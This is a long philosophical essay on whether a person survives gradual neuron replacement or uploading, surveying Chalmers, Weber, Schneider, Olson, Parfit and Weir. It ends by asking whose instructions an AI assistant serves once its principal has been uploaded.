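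In his most careful formulation, Chalmers concludes that we could survive gradual uploading insofar as we ordinarily survive over many years. This depends on the circuits exactly matching the tissue they replace, since small errors could otherwise build up over the hundred months.

### An unbroken stream of consciousness

The procedure might take only hours, with the patient awake all the time. For this case, Chalmers has another argument.

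1. Replacing one neuron or a small group does not interrupt consciousness, so the patient's consciousness is continuous from moment to moment.
2. If consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives throughout.

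The second step is safer than the heap argument it may resemble, because continuity does not require any one part to last throughout, just as a rope can be unbroken although each fibre is only a few inches long. The first step depends on the replacement being slow. Chalmers concedes that if the whole procedure took seconds, the surgeons would be replacing such large pieces of brain from one moment to the next that continuity would be less certain.

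In *She won't be me*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore holds that whenever she seems to be conscious there is a new, short-lived self, and that a moment before there may have been a different one or none. On her view, opinions, skills and knowledge carry on, but no self does. If she is right, Dave does not survive the operation, but he would not have lasted through an ordinary day without it either, so her view does not contradict the comparison between gradual uploading and everyday life.

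*The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) also criticises the appeal to a stream, which some people use to reject scan-and-copy uploading because it would break the stream. Sleep and general anaesthesia break it too, at least if the stream consists of waking thoughts. Some of Keith Wiley's opponents say that enough brain activity continues in the background to preserve the person. Wiley answers with people who drowned in freezing water and were revived after their bodies had cooled to about 13°C. Neural activity effectively stops at around 21°C, so these patients had none for a time, yet nobody regards them as replacements for the people who fell in.

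These cases are good evidence that a person can survive without an unbroken stream. They are compatible with Chalmers's argument, which needs only the claim that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. But they mean the argument can't be used to show that scan-and-copy uploading is fatal. Wiley describes a way to save the stream theory, which he takes from the philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne. On their account, the capacity for continuous experience has to last, but it doesn't have to be in use the whole time. A chilled brain could keep that capacity. Wiley finds this a reasonable way to bridge the gap, but he thinks identity depends on a person's present experience of their memories, which an upload made from a scan would also have.

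Chalmers predicts that most people will come to accept gradual uploading as survival, just as he expects them to accept that partly silicon friends are conscious. He expects patients to say that everything seems the same and that they are still here. Their families will find it very unnatural to think that the procedure is killing them, and that belief will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". The forecast is plausible, but it is weak evidence of survival, because someone rebuilt from a scan would say the same things just as sincerely. Families would also find gradual uploading easier to accept, whether or not the person survived, because there would be no day on which one body stopped and another started.

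### Speed and distance

If Dave can survive a replacement that takes eight years or eight hours, it is hard to see why a faster one would kill him. Chalmers imagines speeding it up to minutes, then to seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. He thinks this gives some support to the view that people could survive instant uploading, though he is not certain of it. Wiley and Koene apply the same reasoning to distance, and conclude that either gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading both preserve the person or neither does.

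The 1,000-day operation, at 1,000 neurons per second, is towards the slow end of a range of possible speeds. Even Dave's replacement over a hundred months would require more than 300 per second. At 10,000 per second, replacement takes 100 days, and at a million per second it takes one day. The fastest case is instant replacement. Since the end product is by assumption the same at every speed, Wiley and Koene ask where in this range the patient stops surviving.

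Wiley and Koene conclude that the rate of replacement makes no difference to whether the person survives. If it did, there might be a sharp cut-off, so that a patient lives at one rate and dies at a very slightly faster one, or a blend, in which faster procedures preserve less of the original person and create more of a new one. They think both options are indefensible. No particular rate seems to be the right place for a cut-off. As for a blend, they cannot see what it would mean to create only a fraction of a new person, or how two atomically identical brains could contain different mixtures of people.

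Wiley and Koene treat distance in the same way. Gradual replacement also involves jumps in space, though it may seem to leave the mind in place, because each artificial neuron takes over the job of a neuron perhaps 10 to 100 microns away. If a jump of microns is harmless and a jump of metres across a room, as in scan-and-copy uploading, is fatal, there must again be a cut-off or a blend. They suspect that people excuse the short jumps only because microns are too small for us to notice, and they ask whether much smaller or larger aliens would draw the line elsewhere.

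They also point out that the tiny jumps in a whole brain add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. That total is misleading, because if a million people in a crowd each take one step to the left, the crowd has moved only one step. But the argument about distance doesn't depend on the total, only on each jump being greater than zero.

If speed makes no difference, gradual replacement is equivalent to instant replacement, and if distance makes no difference either, both are equivalent to scan-and-copy uploading. A patient cannot learn from this whether any of these procedures is safe. Someone who is sure that scan-and-copy uploading is death can use the same equivalence to conclude that gradual replacement is death too.

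Wiley and Koene prefer the optimistic direction, partly because we say that a book or a song survives in its copies. Goldwater points out that a novel survives the burning of its manuscript if there is another copy, because novels are abstract and many physical objects can carry the same one. A painting is one particular object, so it is lost when the canvas burns, however good the reproductions are. Goldwater argues that a person could survive being uploaded as information only if people were like novels in this respect, and that the leading theories of personal identity treat people as particular things.

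Wiley and Koene deny that this is a heap argument. With a heap, everyone agrees at the start that the two ends differ, but whether they differ in uploading is the point in dispute. Wiley and Koene say we should assume that they don't until someone explains why they would. They add that no one could detect a link between speed and survival, since the resulting brain is the same either way, so we should prefer the simpler theory without it.

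The point about detection supports their side less than they think. With scan-and-copy uploading, too, no test could show that the person survived rather than being replaced by a perfect successor. But they are right to ask for an explanation.

### Ships, trees and cars

Weber begins his answer with ordinary objects, for which the speed of replacement seems to matter. A tree that loses its leaves in winter and grows new ones in spring is still the same tree, but if something instantly destroyed and replaced all its cells, there would be a new tree. Similarly, a car that comes back from the garage with a few new parts is still your car. If the mechanics threw away every part and built the same model from new ones, it would be a different car.

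The traditional example is the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one at a time over many years until none of the original wood remains. Most people find it natural to call it the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch would arguably be a new ship, even if the two matched atom for atom. As Weber notes against Wiley and Koene, whether a later thing is the same as an earlier one depends partly on how the earlier one caused it, and not only on what each is like.

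Chalmers discusses the ship too, and says that a pessimist about instant uploading could use it to argue that the intermediate stages are vital to passing identity along. He thinks this is the pessimist's best reply. But he is wary of applying it to people, because whether a ship is "the same" may be just a matter of how we choose to talk, while our own survival seems to be a deeper question. Weber would instead say that if speed matters for trees and cars, anyone who says it doesn't matter for people has to justify treating people differently.

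### How a new part becomes an old one

It would still be odd if speed mattered in itself. A film of the planks being exchanged shows the same events whether we play it slowly or quickly. Weber agrees, and says that speed matters only because it affects immanent causation, which happens within a single object, unlike a cue striking a ball. For example, a ball is red and round now mainly because it was red and round a moment ago. Weber holds that a thing lasts only if its own earlier states do enough to bring about its later ones. On this view, if a Michelangelo statue crumbled centuries ago and we arranged all its original matter just as it was, the result would be a replica, because its shape would come from our work and not from the statue's own earlier state.

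Weber argues that gradual replacement passes this test, even though no original part remains at the end, because a replacement counts as an old part once it has been working in the system for a while. It then helps to take in the next replacement. This requires enough old parts to remain at every step. Instant replacement leaves none, so the first state of the new brain comes entirely from new parts.

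Parfit described much the same idea about forty years earlier, using the example of a club of fifty members that can admit a new member only in the presence of forty-nine existing ones. The club can replace all its members if they resign one at a time and a newcomer joins after each resignation, but if all fifty resign together, nobody can join and the club ceases to exist. He applied this to brains by imagining a surgeon who replaces a diseased brain with healthy replicas of its parts. The brain continues to exist if the surgeon replaces a hundredth of it in each of a hundred operations, but not if the surgeon removes all of it before inserting any replicas.

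In Parfit's cases, a part belongs to the brain as soon as it is joined to the rest. Weber assumes that this takes time, so the speed of replacement matters even when surgeons replace only a little at once. His example is an object made of 100 identical parts, all equally involved in causing the object's next state. A new part becomes old after three units of time, so at time 10, the parts fitted at times 8, 9 and 10 are still new and the rest are old.

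| Parts replaced per unit of time | Replaced by time 10 | Still new at time 10 | Share of old parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 70% |

(Weber's paper misprints the shares as 0.97%, 0.85% and 0.7%.) Weber measures immanent causation by the share of old parts, so faster replacement gives a lower level. The level falls only at first. At one part per unit of time, it reaches 97 percent at time 3 and stays there until the last replacement at time 100.

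At the fastest rate in the table, none of the original 100 parts is left at time 10, yet 70 percent of the parts count as old. A person who thinks only the original tissue can carry Dave's identity would put that figure at zero, so the model will not persuade them. For someone who already accepts that a thing can outlast all its original parts, the model explains how speed could matter.

The model also doesn't specify how slow the replacement must be. During steady replacement, the share of new parts is the time a new part takes to become an old one divided by the time the whole procedure takes. If an artificial neuron needed a day to become an old part, a 1,000-day procedure would never have more than 0.1 percent new parts, but a one-day procedure would end with only new parts. If it needed only a second, the one-day procedure would be almost as good as the 1,000-day one. Weber chose three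 units as an illustration and gives no estimate for a brain, and it is not obvious what anyone would measure to find one.

In the instant replacement that Wiley and Koene describe, artificial neurons monitor the biological ones before a master switch turns them on, so the old brain does shape the new one. Weber does not count this as immanent causation, because the devices have played no active part in the brain's work. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the person's survival depend heavily on whether a device has been switched on.

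### From the brain to the person

This shows at most that one piece of mental hardware lasts through gradual replacement, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy uploading each involve two. If a person's survival requires the same hardware to keep supporting their mental life, only the gradually replaced patient survives. Weber finds this requirement in what he calls the narrow mental view, on which a person's later mental states must come from their earlier ones through a continuing brain. The wide mental view allows any cause, including a scan. Weber says the narrow view has the best claim to be the standard one.

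A 2009 poll of 931 professional philosophers, reported by Chalmers, casts some doubt on that. It asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 percent called this survival and 22 percent called it death. On the narrow view it should be death, since the brain is new. Many of these philosophers therefore seem to hold something closer to the wide view, and need not prefer gradual replacement on Weber's grounds.

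Weber points out that a different theory, that we are biological organisms, could also favour the gradual procedure. If an organism can outlive its original brain, a patient could survive having the brain replaced inside a living body, but would not survive a scan that destroyed the body. But this theory would not show that the patient in Moravec's operation survives, because that patient's body dies at the end.

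Parfit's two cases end with the same new parts in the same arrangement. They differ only in the order in which the surgeon removes the old parts and inserts the new ones. Parfit could not believe that so small a difference could determine whether the person lives or dies, even though he accepted that it determined whether the brain was the same brain.

### Borderline cases of survival

Weber's explanation does not remove the problem that Wiley and Koene started with. Immanent causation comes in degrees, and replacement procedures range continuously from the slowest to the instantaneous, so Weber has to accept either that survival stops at some exact point in the range or that in some cases there is no definite fact about whether the patient survived. He admits that neither option is attractive, but replies that anyone who thinks trees and cars can survive slow replacement but not sudden replacement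 has already accepted one of them. Theories of vagueness offer ways to accept either.

Even if there are borderline cases of survival, Weber thinks it more plausible that a person survives completely above some threshold of immanent causation than that every small drop makes survival less complete. Doubtful cases would arise only below the threshold, whose position may itself be vague. On this view, Dave would be no less himself after having the operation in fifty months instead of a hundred.

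Weber argues that there may be cases in which it is indefinite whether a person survives, though many people will feel that they must either wake up tomorrow or not. He traces this feeling to the way we imagine our own futures from the inside. We can imagine having an experience, or try to imagine having none, but we cannot imagine a borderline case. He argues that this is a limit on our imagination and that such cases may still be possible.

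This might explain the feeling away, but no examination of the finished brain could show whether a patient who chose a moderately fast procedure had survived. Either way, the person who woke up would be fully conscious and would remember agreeing to the operation. Weber says he would rather have the gradual version himself. If he is right about immanent causation, slower is safer, but nobody yet knows how slow the procedure would have to be.

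## The case that the person does not survive, or that there is no deep fact

Susan Schneider, who proposed testing chips by asking their users whether they had lost any experience, argues that the patient might die during the replacement even if the chips support consciousness. A different conscious person might then carry on with the same memories. She thinks we should be much less confident of survival than Weber, who expects a slowly replaced brain to remain the same brain and the person to go on living with it.

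### Patterns and copies

Many advocates of uploading think a person is a pattern of information, a view Schneider calls patternism. The pattern is the brain's whole computational organization, including its senses, memory, attention and reasoning. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years although the water is always changing. If patternism is right, a silicon brain that carried out the same computations as yours would still be you.

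Schneider objects that we can copy a pattern but not a person. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy the configuration of his brain into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but after the scan he is still in the tube with his tumour, and the android takes over his possessions. Patternism implies that both are Jake, but they are two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

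A patternist could also require that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. The man who goes to the moon does this, and the android does not. Schneider thinks this requirement would mean that no one could survive any kind of uploading, but gradual replacement seems to be an exception. If surgeons replace the neurons where they are, the brain never leaves the skull, and the patient has both the right pattern and a continuous path.

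The philosopher Eric Olson denies that a person could survive uploading, but he accepts that the gradual version avoids most problems about copies. *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* imagines two societies that each own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to build a replica that can answer questions about his work, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract visitors. If a scan can preserve a person, both projects should be possible, yet the two societies would have to do the same thing. Olson doesn't think anyone could construct a similar puzzle about gradual uploading.

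Olson also argues that people are not patterns, because people change and patterns do not. If you move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern does not become circular. Goldwater replies that writers can revise novels and composers can revise symphonies, so perhaps some abstract objects can change. He claims only that uploading could not preserve people unless they were like novels, not that they are. He compares uploading to faxing, which sends the information on a page and leaves the page behind.

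Goldwater therefore thinks "gradual uploading" is the wrong name for what happens to Chalmers's Dave. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not faxing it, and similarly, a patient who receives artificial neurons one at a time becomes a cyborg, not an upload. Goldwater allows that a person might survive this, but denies that it gives us any reason to think a person could survive having their information sent to a computer.

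His distinction depends on where the new parts are. Chips inside the skull replace parts of the patient, but Moravec's surgeon moves the work of each layer to a computer beside the operating table. We could say that the patient's brain now extends to the computer, or that the surgeon is building a copy there one layer at a time. The second description fits Goldwater's account better, because he does not count rebuilding something outside its original boundaries as replacing its parts.

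### Merge

Schneider's best-known example of gradual change also moves the mind outside the body. A fictional "Center for Mind Design" sells mental enhancements, including Merge, which over five years gradually augments all of the customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) set the scene in 2045 and ask whether you should buy Merge.

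Merge replaces living tissue with computers and changes how the customer thinks. The two changes are dangerous under different theories of what a person is.

| What a person essentially is | Exact replacement with artificial parts | Radical mental change in a living brain |
|---|---|---|
| A living brain and body | Fatal at some stage | Survivable |
| A chain of psychological continuity | Survivable | Fatal if it breaks the chain |
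| A soul | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays |
| Nothing (there is no self) | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die |

Someone who believes in psychological continuity has little reason to worry about flawless neuron replacement, but might have reason to avoid Zen Garden. Someone who thinks they are their brain should worry about the new material but not much about Zen Garden's meditation. Both have reason to worry about Merge.

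Schneider uses the term "brain drain" for the danger of replacing too much tissue. If you are your brain, at some stage in Merge so little of it will be left that you will have died. Neither you nor your friends would notice, because whoever was there afterwards would remember signing the contract. Turner and Schneider think researchers might eventually find out whether chips support consciousness, but do not see how anyone could test a theory of identity.

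They recommend "metaphysical humility". They say enhancements should work alongside living tissue rather than replace it, and regulators should require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over identity, perhaps with counselling like that offered before genetic tests. Schneider had already argued in *Future Minds* that this dispute bears on any argument for or against enhancement.

This is reasonable advice for a healthy customer, but less useful to someone whose brain is failing, who will die without the procedure. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if a brain tumour left her a month to live, she might try some chips and hope that brain drain would not happen.

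Her caution also depends on the possibility that replacing neurons with a new material could kill the person. Anyone who thinks silicon would kill you has to explain why you can survive the replacement of your brain's molecules but not a change in the kind of material it is made of.

### If we are organisms

One possible reason the person does not survive is that we are living things and silicon chips are not. Olson thinks that each of us is an animal. In *Replies*, Olson (2008) sees no good reason to deny that the animal where you are now thinks your thoughts. He admits that the same reasoning seems to apply to your head, which is also there and seems able to think. His best answer is that there may be no heads, only animals and particles, and he says this is the part he likes least.

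On Olson's account, an animal exists for as long as its biological life continues, whatever happens to its memory and character. An embryo can therefore grow into an adult several trillion times its size and still be the same animal. Olson thinks an animal might even survive being reduced to a head, given enough life support.

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker believes that she would still exist if artificial gadgets gradually replaced all her parts. Olson disagrees because he thinks an organism could not become an inorganic machine. But if only the patient's brain is replaced, their body still breathes, digests food and heals. If life is what matters, it is natural to say that the animal has survived with an artificial organ, as it might with an artificial heart.

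The brainstem makes this less certain because it regulates breathing and heartbeat. If an artificial part took over that job, it might be unclear whether the animal was still alive or a machine was just keeping its body going. S. Matthew Liao argues in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2009) that people who think we are organisms can accept survival through inorganic replacement. The organisms we know are carbon-based, but he sees no reason why all organisms must be. A reader commenting on the paper asks whether the body and the device would sustain each other. If the device sustained the body and got nothing back, the device might be the real organism and the body only its covering.

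The patient may not have wanted this kind of survival. If psychology is irrelevant, the animal could survive with chips that produced no experience or gave it someone else's personality. The organism view also implies that customers of Merge would still be the animals on the ground when all their mental functions were running in the cloud, and that they would die when those animals died.

Olson objects to scanning because he thinks a material thing, whether or not it is an animal, can exchange all its matter over time but not all at once. That is why nobody can send a shoe by telegraph. He suspects this is because of immanent causation, the idea Weber uses to explain why slowness matters. Olson doubted that anyone believed uploading was possible gradually but not all at once, because he found it hard to see what could explain the difference. Weber has since defended that view. They seem to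 agree about what it takes for a material thing to last, but Olson thinks the thing that has to last is an animal, while Weber thinks it may be the hardware that supports a mind.

### Whether small steps can hide a death

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued in 2012 that uploading a person slowly does not help them survive. According to Goldwater, they think that however long uploading takes, there will be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the functional isomorph comes into existence. Olson reports that they also think uploading would involve a gap in the person's existence, which no material thing can have, although he could not understand their argument for this. If they are right, gradual uploading ends the person's existence just as instant uploading does, but later.

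Chalmers answered that they had misunderstood the procedure, because the brain goes from 100 percent biological to 99 percent and so on, and no new system comes into existence all at once. He is right about nanotransfer, in which each chip joins a brain that is already working. But a procedure can be slow without being gradual in this sense. If the company behind Merge spent five years recording a customer's mental functions and then switched on the complete copy, the procedure would be a slow scan. If each function started working in the cloud as soon as the tissue stopped performing it, and the customer used both together in the meantime, there would be no single moment when a new system came into existence. Schneider's description of Merge suggests this second arrangement, though it leaves out the details.

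Corabi and Schneider also object to Chalmers's argument that the patient would survive because their stream of consciousness would be continuous, an objection Weir (2024) takes up in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. There could be experience at every moment, they argue, even if the early experiences belonged to the patient and the later ones to a new artificial intelligence. If "continuous" means that one person has all the experiences, Chalmers is assuming his conclusion, and if it means something weaker, his conclusion doesn't follow.

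This is a gap in the argument. But if the experiences flow into one another as they normally do, one person would have to replace another mid-thought without changing the thought. That is easiest to believe if a person is something beyond a brain, its memories and its experiences.

Weir adds an objection to Chalmers's argument about Dave, in which surgeons replace Dave's brain 1 percent at a time. Weir thinks he could survive having 1 percent of his own brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it does not follow that he could survive with a brain that was 90 percent Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of the tissue they replace, but Weir says we cannot rely on this difference without assuming that preserving the brain's function preserves the person.

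He is right that surviving the first step does not guarantee surviving the ninetieth. But if Lego replaced the neurons, the patient would lose one ability after another and then die, which anyone could see without a theory of identity. Perfect circuits would cause no such decline.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks the self could be lost suddenly. He says that arguing from small steps is "always fallacious" because it denies the reality of change. Water can cool degree by degree and stay liquid, and then it freezes. In the same way, the self might survive replacement up to a "critical point" and then disappear, perhaps with another self taking its place. Hauskeller does not say that a single neuron would be decisive, but one would have to be if surgeons replaced neurons one at a time and the change were perfectly sharp.

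Danaher (2013), in *Can we upload our minds?*, agrees that a series of harmless steps can end in a fundamental change. But he thinks you would have to regard certain brain cells as "magical" to believe that gradual replacement could never preserve a person. Hauskeller's comparison with freezing is also weak, because we can see ice and explain how it forms, whereas Hauskeller doesn't explain why the self would vanish or how anyone could tell that it had.

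Hauskeller does say that the loss is very likely, but he is discussing a different case, Kurzweil's story of a man called Jack who gets one implant after another and finally has his whole brain scanned and copied to a computer. Hauskeller thinks this last step is probably fatal because it copies Jack instead of preserving him through a series of changes. A patient whose neurons are replaced one by one until none are left does not need to be scanned and copied.

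### Parfit and the half-replaced brain

Hauskeller assumes that the patient must either be the same self or not. Derek Parfit thought that question might have no answer. He believed that a person's survival consists in physical and psychological continuities, with no soul or other deep fact behind them, and these continuities can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

Parfit thought the identity of people could be like the identity of nations. A historian could know everything about the people, territory, laws and culture of England before and after 1066 and still have to decide how much continuity to require for it to count as the same nation, because there would be no further fact to discover.

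Weir applies this to a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half of your brain with powerful silicon circuits. Someone will wake up with the other half of your brain and many of your traits. For Parfit, once you know how much of your brain, memory and character will carry over, you know everything there is to know. Whether to call that person "you" is then, in his words, "merely verbal", though it seems obvious that the person will either be you or not.

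The upgrade changes the patient's mind as well as their brain, whereas Dave keeps all his memories, plans and character. Parfit's preferred form of the theory requires psychological continuity that does not branch. By that standard, Dave is not a borderline case at fifty months, when half his brain is artificial, or even at a hundred. He is one only on the view that identity consists in physical continuity.

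Parfit went further and argued that identity is not what matters. If our choice of where to draw the line is partly arbitrary, nothing important should depend on it. He also argued from branching. Suppose that having your mind uploaded to one computer would be as good as ordinary survival, and that technicians then upload it to a second computer as well. The two uploads are different people with equally good claims to be you, so it seems that neither can be. But the second upload has taken nothing away from the first. "How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. He concluded that we have reason to care about continuity rather than identity, and both branches preserve continuity.

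If Parfit is right, a patient should ask how much of their mental life will carry over rather than whether the result will really be them. But he thought this continuity deserves less concern than people usually have for their own futures, and that the concern should shrink as the continuity weakens.

Olson doubts that psychological continuity is all we care about. He imagines kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, build a computer person exactly like him, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. Even if he were completely selfish, he would have them torture the computer person. Most people would probably do the same, though Olson says he is not very confident about what follows from this. The computer person in his example has no physical connection with him and competes with someone who does. A gradually replaced patient is physically connected to the original at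 every step and usually has no competitor, so we might reasonably care more about that patient's future.

### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's work against transhumanists, who say we should want to become artificial because we will then escape death and enjoy a much better life. Weir thinks this makes sense only if identity is a deep fact, since otherwise our own survival would not matter so much. But to explain how we could survive the change, transhumanists say that a person is just a pattern or a chain of continuities. They therefore rely on one view of identity to argue that we should want to survive as uploads, and on an opposed view to argue that we could.

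Weir considers three replies. One is that a transhumanist could accept that identity consists in continuities and insist that it still matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares this to a man who loves cubes, and who should not stop loving them when he learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably stop valuing it when they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz.

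Mark Johnston proposes a compromise in which identity normally matters, but in a few bizarre cases we can extend our self-concern to people who are not us. Weir replies that transhumanists plan to create exactly those cases. He also considers David Lewis's proposal that if you are going to have two uploads, two people shared your body all along, and both survive. But if someone then destroys the computer running one upload, one of those people dies, even though somebody psychologically continuous with them lives on. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person could reasonably want only continuity, not their own survival.

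The second way out is to accept that identity is a deep fact and argue that the person would survive the procedure. Weir rejects the obvious argument for this, Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading, for the reasons already given. Weir also doubts some transhumanists' hope that a superintelligent AI will work out which procedures are safe. If identity is independent of all the physical and psychological facts, the AI would need data about the movements of souls, which more computing power would not provide.

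Finally, transhumanists could stop promising survival and say that the continuities are worth preserving for their own sake. Weir thinks this is coherent but unlikely to appeal to many people. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who values the continuities should want to keep them strong, and so prefer modest changes to radical ones.

Weir's argument is a serious problem for someone who wants to become a superintelligent being who barely resembles their present self, but much less so for a patient who wants an exact replacement for an ageing brain, because that patient is already keeping the psychological continuities as strong as possible. The amethyst example is also less convincing here, because not everyone values their future because of a supposed deep fact. A woman who wants to finish her book and see her grandchildren grow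 up may not care whether there is one. And if Parfit is right that no such fact exists, keeping her biological brain would not give her one either.

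## Whether the uploaded person keeps their authority over an AI

Parfit thought a patient should care about how much of their mental life carries over, not about whether the result will be them. An AI that works for the patient must still decide whether the resulting person has authority over it. Suppose Ana has an AI that pays her bills and books her travel, and surgeons gradually replace all her neurons. Afterwards, someone with her memories tells the AI to sell her house. The AI must either treat that person as its principal or refuse, even though philosophers are unlikely to have agreed by then on whether Ana survived.

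### What a principal's standing rests on

The traditional view is that authority depends on numerical identity. Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that identity is "the foundation of all rights and obligations", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) traces a similar assumption to John Locke. On this view, the person who wakes up can sell the house because it is Ana's and she is Ana. A twin could not sell it, however closely she resembled Ana, and Ana could still sell it after a religious conversion that changed most of her values. Identity also ensures that the AI never has two rival Anas to obey, since two people cannot both be her. The view also fits how we care about each other. As Weir notes, we want our friends themselves to be happy, not just people with their characteristics. Perhaps a loyal AI should likewise be loyal to Ana herself rather than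 to whoever is most like her.

In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), the philosopher David Shoemaker argues that several concerns that seem to depend on identity depend on ownership instead. These include responsibility for past actions, anticipation of future experiences and compensation for injuries. In each case, he argues, what matters is whether the action, experience or injury is yours, and it can be yours even if you are not identical to whoever acted or suffered. If five people rob a bank together, the robbery belongs fully to each of them, although none of them is identical to the group. If a man orders his children to smash your valuables, the damage is his doing even though he broke nothing himself.

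Ownership also takes different forms. Shoemaker imagines breaking the wrist of a man called Johann, who then enters a fugue state and becomes, psychologically, a different person called Sebastian. Healing Sebastian's wrist makes up for the injury, because he has Johann's body. But if the injury had been to Johann's brain and had destroyed a love of cats that guided his life, restoring that love would not compensate Sebastian, who wants to be a comedian who makes fun of cats.

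Standing may well divide in the same way as the items on Shoemaker's list, though it is not one of them. He points out that when a brain injury completely changes a woman's personality, people still treat her as the owner of her car and as married to the same person. In that case, property and marriage follow the body. In a contrasting case of Olson's, which Shoemaker also discusses, a man called Prince dies during an operation, and technicians put his preserved cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into a newly built replica of him. Olson expects people to treat the replica as they treated Prince, and even let him use Prince's bank account, although Olson thinks the replica is not Prince. If no single relation explains both cases, Ana's AI may need separate answers about her money, her medical care and her private letters.

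Continuity of values and memory is a natural alternative to identity as the basis for authority. Ana's AI acts for her when she is absent, so it needs to know what she is trying to achieve. Someone who shares her aims and remembers her reasons can best tell it. If the person who wakes up no longer has her values, an AI that obeys that person is using Ana's money to pursue someone else's aims.

Shoemaker's discussion of responsibility suggests that a chain of small changes is not enough to keep someone responsible for their earlier actions. Someone who slides slowly into a fugue state is linked to their earlier self at every step, but he thinks the actions they take in that state do not belong to the person who comes out of it. A blow to the head, by contrast, might break most of the chain but spare the few values that led to an earlier action, and that action would still be theirs. By analogy,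 an AI should ask whether the values behind Ana's original instructions have lasted, and not only whether she resembles the Ana of a month ago. But requiring her to keep the same values seems too strict. We let people change their minds about politics, religion and their own children without taking away their bank accounts, and it would be unfair to hold Ana to a higher standard because her neurons are artificial.

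Banks check who their customers are and, in doubtful cases, whether they understand what they are signing, without needing a theory of identity. This suggests that standing depends on present competence and consent. Competence explains how Ana could lose control of her money through dementia while remaining Ana. But competence alone is not enough, because a competent stranger has no right to sell her house.

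Before the first operation, Ana could authorize whoever comes out of the last one to manage her affairs. That person would then have authority either as Ana or as someone she had appointed, and the AI would not need to know which. This seems to be the most useful practical answer, but it has limits. Ana can transfer her savings to someone else but not her marriage, and her consent covers only the procedure the surgeons described to her. If she did not survive the operations, her appointee may have to act more like an executor than an owner.

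Standing might also depend on **recognition by others**. Ana's signature can transfer a house only because banks, buyers and courts accept it. If they all treat the uploaded person as Ana, an AI that refuses to is overruling everyone else based on its own theory. The philosopher Marya Schechtman, whose work Shoemaker discusses, has a deeper version of this idea, in which a person is whoever lives the kind of life that humans typically live in a culture, with its relationships and shared history. A daughter doesn't need an extra argument to explain why she still loves a mother with severe dementia. Whatever was in her skull, someone who continued Ana's marriage, job and friendships might be living Ana's life in this sense.

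Shoemaker objects that this explains too little. He compares it to a parent who answers every question a child asks about the family dog with "because he's a dog". Recognition can also be unjust. For centuries, many legal systems did not let married women control their own property, and most of us now think those women had a right that the law failed to recognize. An AI that deferred completely to recognition would have had to side with the law.

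The remaining possible basis for the person's authority is that they **have experiences that can go well or badly**. This is a much better reason to look after someone than to obey them, although it does seem pointless to serve someone for whom nothing can be better or worse.

### Taking instructions from someone and serving their good

A principal is normally both the source of an AI's instructions and the person whose good it serves. The AI developer Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The document defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should merely take into account. If Claude negotiates for Ana, for example, it should be honest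 and considerate towards the other party, but should not represent that party's interests.

The constitution lists three types of principal, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. Even a Claude model can be a principal when it directs other copies of Claude. By this standard, the uploaded Ana would be a user once she started talking to Claude.

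That does not settle whether the uploaded user can sell Ana's house. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If Ana died during the replacement, the house belongs to her estate and lies outside the new user's purview. Claude can therefore use the constitution to identify who is giving the instruction, but not to determine who owns the house. The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing, which assumes that they can flourish.

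That assumption might fail. If a biological theory of consciousness is true, Ana's chips might preserve her reasoning perfectly but produce no experience. She would still remember what she wanted, understand what a sale involves and give consistent orders, so she would be as good a source of instructions as before. But she could not enjoy a holiday or feel relief from a painkiller. Chalmers says that an upload of this kind would have at best a "zombified existence", with greatly diminished meaning and value. A patient with advanced dementia, by contrast, may be able to suffer but no longer able to give reliable instructions, so an AI should care for that patient without always obeying them.

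The difference would matter for particular requests. If the unfeeling Ana told her AI to pay her grandchildren's school fees, the children would benefit and the AI would be carrying out a plan that the earlier Ana had made. If she asked for a heated swimming pool for herself, there might be nobody to enjoy it. But some philosophers think that getting what you want is good for you even if you feel no satisfaction. On their view, even an unfeeling upload could benefit from getting what it wanted.

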